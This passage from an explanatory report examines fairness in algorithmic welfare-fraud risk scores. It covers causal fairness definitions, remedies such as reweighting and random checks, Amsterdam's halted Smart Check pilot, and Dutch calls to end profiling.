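A European office could probably not use this alternative, because it treats people differently because of their ethnicity. It checks everyone with foreign income in the first group but only 15 per cent of such people in the second. In this example, no rule that ignores ethnicity beats the lottery on both counts, because moving checks towards people with foreign income always moves them towards the second group. The best policies in the general proof may also need a different cut-off for each group.

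The result also depends on whose preferences count, because the proof covers only preferences about outcomes, such as how many students graduate and who they are. People who think that honest recipients should face the same chance of a check regardless of their group might prefer the lottery, since the alternative checks every honest pensioner in the first group who has foreign income.

Nilforoshan and colleagues describe several exceptions to their results. If ethnicity shifts everyone's test score by the same fixed amount, a college can undo the shift and still select on merit. The linear welfare score in the previous section works this way, because the analyst can calculate each person's background exactly. The lottery result also does not apply when path-specific fairness compares broader groups instead of people with identical files, though such policies are still usually dominated.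 One definition of fairness requires that rejected applicants in each group would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted, and policies that meet it can avoid domination in some populations.

The proof has practical implications even for offices that reject the preferences it assumes. If only one recorded variable is unaffected by ethnicity, a strict definition of fairness can make the whole decision depend on it. In the college example, adding age would mean admitting people by age alone, regardless of their test scores. The strictest FairTrade models had a similar problem. The only recorded facts they could use directly were a person's change in purchasing power and their partner's gender, and it would be hard to justify a home visit with either.

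Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather choose the policy with the best expected consequences, counting any preference for diversity among them. That also requires causal estimates, such as what a check does to the person who receives it, and agreement about what counts as a good result. They acknowledge that both are hard to get. Their argument gives a welfare office a strong reason to work out who would be checked under the resulting policy before imposing a causal definition on a score. The office still has reason to measure pathways, because an estimate can help it find a problem even if it doesn't determine the remedy.

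### A claim that matches the evidence

A useful causal claim includes the graph and the choices about legitimacy that it depends on. For the interview ratings, an auditor could calculate the unfair part of ethnicity's effect under each combination of graph and choices.

| Weight of complicated finances (c) | Council accepts foreign income as a reason | Council rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
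| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor could then write that members of the second group get ratings 1 point higher on average, and that this entire difference is unfair if foreign income is not an acceptable reason for suspicion. If it is acceptable, the unfair part of the difference is between −1 and 1 point, and the auditor cannot tell from the records whether officials are lenient, neutral or harsh towards the second group. The auditor should add that these conclusions assume that complicated finances are equally common in both groups.

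The rows and columns reflect different kinds of disagreement. Better evidence about the interviews could remove some rows, but only a council decision can remove a column. Zanna and colleagues treat "cannot be determined" as a legitimate audit result. They warn that people in an institution drop a finding's conditions as they pass it on, so that "no pathway found in this graph" becomes "ethnicity has no effect".

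Uncertainty about causes can also become an excuse for inaction. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) describes a 2018 American report on policing that noted many studies of racial disparities, then added that there was often little data on whether race influenced the police "in a causal sense". In the welfare example, it is certain that there is a 1-point gap and that people with more foreign income get higher ratings. Under European law, those two facts could be enough to require the office to justify its use of foreign income, even if nobody establishes the direct effect.

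## Choosing whether to repair, replace or stop the score

The right remedy depends on why the groups' scores differ. If selective checking created the gap, the welfare office can close it without finding fewer violations. If one group breaks the rule more often, closing the gap means missing some violations, and a council has to decide how many it would accept.

### Repairing the score

In the running example, 10 per cent of the 10,000 recipients in the first ethnic group and 60 per cent of the 10,000 in the second have foreign income on file. The office makes 1,920 checks, mostly of people with this flag. In the case considered here, random checks have shown that 10 per cent of flagged people are receiving a benefit unlawfully, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

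| Option | Checked, first group | Checked, second group | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 5.6% | 13.6% | 150 |
| Drop the flag | 9.6% | 9.6% | 92 |
| Set a separate threshold for each group | 9.6% | 9.6% | 134 |
| Make one check in five random | 6.4% | 12.8% | 139 |
| Check all 20,000 recipients | 100% | 100% | 960 |

If the same 960 violations were instead spread evenly, so that flagged people broke the rules no more often than others, every option with 1,920 checks would find about 92 of them. The office could then drop the flag without finding fewer violations.

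Dropping an input makes sense when it predicts violations only because it stands in for ethnicity. It often fails when other inputs, such as household type or address, contain the same information, because a retrained model will rely on those instead. Rotterdam changed its model's variables, but this did not remove the bias. The city has since stopped developing an improved model because it could not rule out bias, according to *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

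An office can also make an input coarser, for instance by recording "income from abroad" instead of the country. This hides the recipient's likely origin, but it can also discard detail relevant to the rule. The citizenship indicator in the Dutch childcare model was unfair partly because it was too coarse.

With separate thresholds, the office closes the gap and still finds 134 violations, because it keeps using the flag within each group. But a recipient with foreign income would have a 34 per cent chance of a check in the first group and a 14 per cent chance in the second. This treats people differently by ethnicity, which European law rarely allows.

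Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each of two groups, and officials labelled 40 in the first group and 60 in the second as violators. One common method gives violators a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 in the first group and 50/60 = 0.83 in the second, and gives non-violators 0.83 in the first group and 1.25 in the second. Violators then make up half of each group's total weight, so inputs that stand in for ethnicity are less useful to the model for predicting the label. The office needs to know people's ethnicity only for training, and the finished model gives identical files the same score. Reweighting is a good remedy if the labels exaggerate one group's violations, but if the difference is real, it trains the model on a false pattern.

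Blocking chosen pathways suits an office with a well-tested causal graph and a council that has rejected specific pathways, but it can make the model's predictions much worse. In the FairTrade study of Dutch welfare data, blocking every pathway removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

### What random checks cost

Suppose an office makes 1,000 checks a year and finds violations in 5 per cent of randomly chosen people and 15 per cent of the people its score selects. It would find 50 violations if all the checks were random and 150 if the score chose them all. If 200 checks were random and the score chose the other 800, it would find 10 + 120 = 130.

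Making 200 random checks a year means missing 20 violations that the score would have found, but it gives the office an estimate of the violation rate that past suspicion has not distorted. Ten violations in 200 checks are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 9 per cent, which is enough to show that a score with a 15 per cent hit rate beats random selection. After five years the range narrows to about 4 to 6.5 per cent. Comparing ethnic groups takes far more checks, so the office should start collecting them before a scandal occurs.

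### Replacing the score

Checking everyone makes sense when a check costs little and is barely intrusive, such as an automatic comparison of declared wages with employers' figures. In the running example, it would take ten times as many checks as the office makes now, which rules out home visits. Checking everyone would give both groups the same rate of checks, but the office would still find violations among 2.8 per cent of the first group and 6.8 per cent of the second. Under a broad definition of fraud, many of these would be honest mistakes.

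Another option is to act only on concrete signals, such as a mismatch in one person's own wage data. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* distinguishes this from risk profiling, which it defines as targeting people based on statistical or group probabilities instead of their own behaviour. Concrete signals work for violations that leave a trace but miss others, such as cash wages or an undeclared partner.

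| Option | Legal risk | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or coarsen an input | Low, though other inputs may still disadvantage a group | The gap returns after retraining |
| Reweight training data | Requires ethnicity or nationality data | Groups look equal in tests but not among new cases |
| Block pathways | Requires ethnicity data, and a court may reject the graph | Hard to see, because a wrong graph gives reassuring results |
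| Separate thresholds | High, probably direct discrimination | People with identical files get different results and complain |
| Add random checks | Low | Officials swap random cases for ones they find suspicious |
| Check everyone | Low for equality, higher for privacy | Backlogs and late payments |
| Concrete signals only | Low if the signal concerns the person's own conduct | Signals about one group prove wrong more often |
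| End the score | Depends on what replaces it | Invisible unless the office measures caseworkers' choices |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on one model. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications should go to investigators, a choice caseworkers had been making by hand. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project from the inside, and Lighthouse Reports tested the model by sending code that the city ran on its own data.

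Developers chose a type of model whose workings people can read and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

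The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These were the original model's results by nationality.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
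| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This can still leave innocent applicants in one group more likely to be flagged, because the proportion of innocent people can differ between groups. The figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others had nothing to investigate. If the city had cut the share of applicants without Dutch nationality who were wrongly flagged from 17.7 to 13.7 per cent, the innocent ones would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for innocent Dutch applicants.

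To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Wrong flags became almost equal across nationalities, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Parents, a group the city had not tested for, also fared worse than before.

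In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction.

| Selection method | Who was more likely to get a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch nationality (by about 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men; Dutch and other nationals about equal |
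| Reweighted model, live | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also flagged more people than intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The threshold was probably too low, given how many violators the training data contained. But according to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model seemed to outperform the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' findings on performance deserve more weight because it published its calculations, although these depend on totals that the city supplied and could not fully reproduce.

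It is reasonable to call the pilot's results on bias inconclusive. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A 22 per cent difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women, and a gap of that size would arise by chance in about one pilot in six. Detecting it reliably would take some 6,400 applications, four times as many as the city had. The reversal could therefore be partly noise, and the pilot was too small to show that the model was fair.

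The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because he could not be sure it did not discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. The project manager had wanted another twelve months. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called for the project to end, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data was therefore disproportionate.

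Stopping was reasonable because the model had no proven benefit to weigh against the risk. But caseworkers could not have met the alderman's standard either. The city went back to a method that it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists the model as out of use but still contains the claim that it treats groups more equally than staff do.

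### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, has stopped using a machine-learning model that flagged people for benefit-fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an investigation of the model in November 2024, and the Swedish data protection authority stepped in from June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It took journalists and a regulator to stop the Swedish model, whereas Amsterdam stopped its model because of the developers' own tests.

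It is less clear whether the Danish authority has withdrawn Model Abroad or Really Single, which Amnesty International exposed. Amnesty's June 2026 report still lists Denmark among nine countries with harmful profiling practices.

### The case for ending profiling

In *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme recommends that the Dutch government stop all current and planned data-driven profiling and instead use random checks or check everyone. It repeated the call in its final report in June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

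The Staatscommissie argues partly on democratic grounds. Agencies present profiling as a technical choice, but treating citizens differently without concrete suspicion is a political one, and the people affected have little say in it. They often don't know that an agency has profiled them, so they cannot object effectively. The Staatscommissie also doubts that technical repairs are enough, citing research for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that concluded quantitative methods alone can neither prove nor remedy discrimination.

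Its most distinctive point is that each agency assesses only its own profile, so no agency sees what happens to a person whom several of them select. Suppose five agencies each check 5.6 per cent of the first group and 13.6 per cent of the second, independently of one another. Members of the second group are 2.4 times as likely to face any given check. But 14 per cent of them would face two or more checks, five times the 2.8 per cent in the first group. In reality the agencies would often use similar inputs and pick the same people, so the burden would be even more concentrated.

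Amnesty International's recommendation is narrower but absolute. It wants states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, and to allow it elsewhere with safeguards. It argues that agencies train models on whatever administrative data they have, that nobody can reliably measure the risk of fraud, and that an agency's choice of what to predict can discriminate even with flawless data. The American tax audits support the last point, since changing what the models predicted changed which group they selected more often. The argument that discrimination is inherent in profiling goes beyond this evidence. A profile built on random checks, with a narrow definition of violation, would avoid some of these defects, though hardly any agency has built one.

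The Staatscommissie is also wary of using profiles to offer help, because an agency can later use the same data to punish. The welfare office decided earlier to use foreign income for offers of help but not for investigations. To keep to that decision, it would have to stop investigators from seeing who received an offer.

### Are random checks as effective?

In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the Staatscommissie's subcommittee on profiling, said research shows random sampling is "just as effective, if not more effective". The Staatscommissie's report makes the more cautious claim that agencies often cannot demonstrate the benefit of profiling. That is a good reason to demand evidence from them, but it does not show that profiling has no benefit.

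The best mathematical support comes from an article on ethnic profiling and terrorism by the scientist William Press, which the Staatscommissie cites. Suppose one of 100 travellers is carrying a weapon. One traveller has a 50 per cent chance of being that person, and the other 99 share the rest equally. Guards who forget whom they have already searched need 100 searches on average, whether they pick people at random or in proportion to their risk. Profiling does not help here because the guards spend half their searches on the same suspect, even if that suspect is innocent.

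A welfare office has a list, so it doesn't need to check the same person twice. Guards who worked down a list from the riskiest person would need 26 searches on average, compared with 50.5 in random order. But the result still applies in part to welfare offices, because a score may pick the same honest recipient year after year.

Profiling can also weaken deterrence. The Staatscommissie notes that groups who expect no checks may take more risks. Suppose the office with 1,000 checks has 20,000 recipients and never checks the 19,000 with the lowest scores. If their violation rate rose by just over half a percentage point, they would commit about 100 more violations, which would cancel out the 100 extra violations the score finds. This is possible, but recipients rarely know their scores, and deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

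Random checks are therefore as effective as a risk score when the score is weak, when it keeps selecting the same people or when deterrence matters a great deal, but not as a general rule. Even Rotterdam's poor model would have found about nine more violations per hundred checks than random selection. The Staatscommissie has the stronger case on the separate question of whether those extra findings justify the harm.

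### The case for keeping a score

If an agency cannot check everyone and rejects random selection, the alternative to a score is usually an official's judgment, which may be no fairer. Employees at the student finance agency DUO added more to the ethnic gap than the score did, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases that nobody tried to correct. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked in the Pulitzer Center article why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

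A score is also easier to test than caseworkers' decisions. An auditor can run it on 10,000 altered files in an afternoon and get the same results each time, whereas caseworkers change their minds and may behave better when they know they are being tested. This advantage exists only if the agency runs such tests or lets others run them. The American tax authority keeps its model confidential, and Rotterdam never ran the test it had written. A flawed rule in a score can also do more harm, because it affects everyone scored, while the biases of individual caseworkers may partly cancel out.

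Some decisions combine a score with human judgement. At DUO, officials chose from a list that the score had already sorted, so the process had the faults of both. An agency that stops using a score should randomise the selection or measure its caseworkers' choices by the same standard as the score. If it does neither, stopping the score may only make the discrimination harder to see.

### How the Dutch government has responded

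The Dutch government has not accepted or rejected the call to stop. On 10 June, Beckerman (2026) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* to carry out the recommendations on profiling. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, replied to the Staatscommissie's report on 2 July in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). He promised one response to all of the Staatscommissie's work but gave no date. Planning that response was still on the agenda in mid-October, according to the ministry's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*.

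The government has chosen softer measures. Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026) reports that Heerma urged public bodies to sign up for a "discrimination test", a procedure for finding risks in their own work. A project team will help them with it for four years, but the minister does not plan to make it compulsory. At a meeting in September, the Staatscommissie's former vice-chair told senators that the test should be more binding, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026).

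Two other plans could matter more for risk scores. The ministry is exploring how to give the whole government access to a "selectivity scan" from the Centraal Planbureau, the government's economic research institute. It is also preparing to extend the equal treatment act to government decisions, with a draft for public consultation in the first half of 2027. At present people can generally complain about such decisions to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights only if the complaint concerns race and social security. But another law allows the tax authority, police and municipalities to combine and analyse data on a large scale, and parliament passed it without the judicial review the data protection authority had wanted.

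### If the score stays

*From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance* (Haitsma, 2025) lists the duties that European law imposes, including data protection impact assessments and, for high-risk AI systems, bias controls and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. These laws leave agencies to work out the details. Haitsma also notes that investigations of the same Dutch case have used different methods and reached different results. An agency should therefore decide on its measures and sample sizes before it sees any results.

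It should put the following in writing before using the score:

- the aim, the exact definition of a violation and the alternatives it considered;
- the reason for each input, the causal graph and the decision on each pathway;
- every version of the model, with its threshold and training data;
- the name of the person who can stop the score, and the result that would oblige them to.

The Staatscommissie would require agencies to show publicly that a profile is necessary and proportionate, to test it for discriminatory effects before using it, and to keep measuring those effects afterwards.

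| What to monitor | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Selection rates by group after the score, after manual selection and after the visit | A gap appears or grows at any step |
| Hit rates of the score and of random checks | The score no longer clearly beats random selection |
| Checks on people who had broken no rule, by group | One group bears more of them without a justification the council has accepted |
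| Combinations, such as mothers with a migration background | An average hides a large gap |
| Successful objections | The original label remains in the training data |
| Delayed payments and new debts after a check | People suffer harm although they did nothing wrong |

In a small agency, some of these figures will be too uncertain to interpret for years. The agency can pool results with others that use similar scores, or accept that it cannot show its score to be fair and choose people at random. No agency can monitor on its own how often the same people are checked, because it doesn't know whom the others have selected. The Staatscommissie wants a central supervisor to test profiles before agencies use them and to examine their combined effect on the same people.
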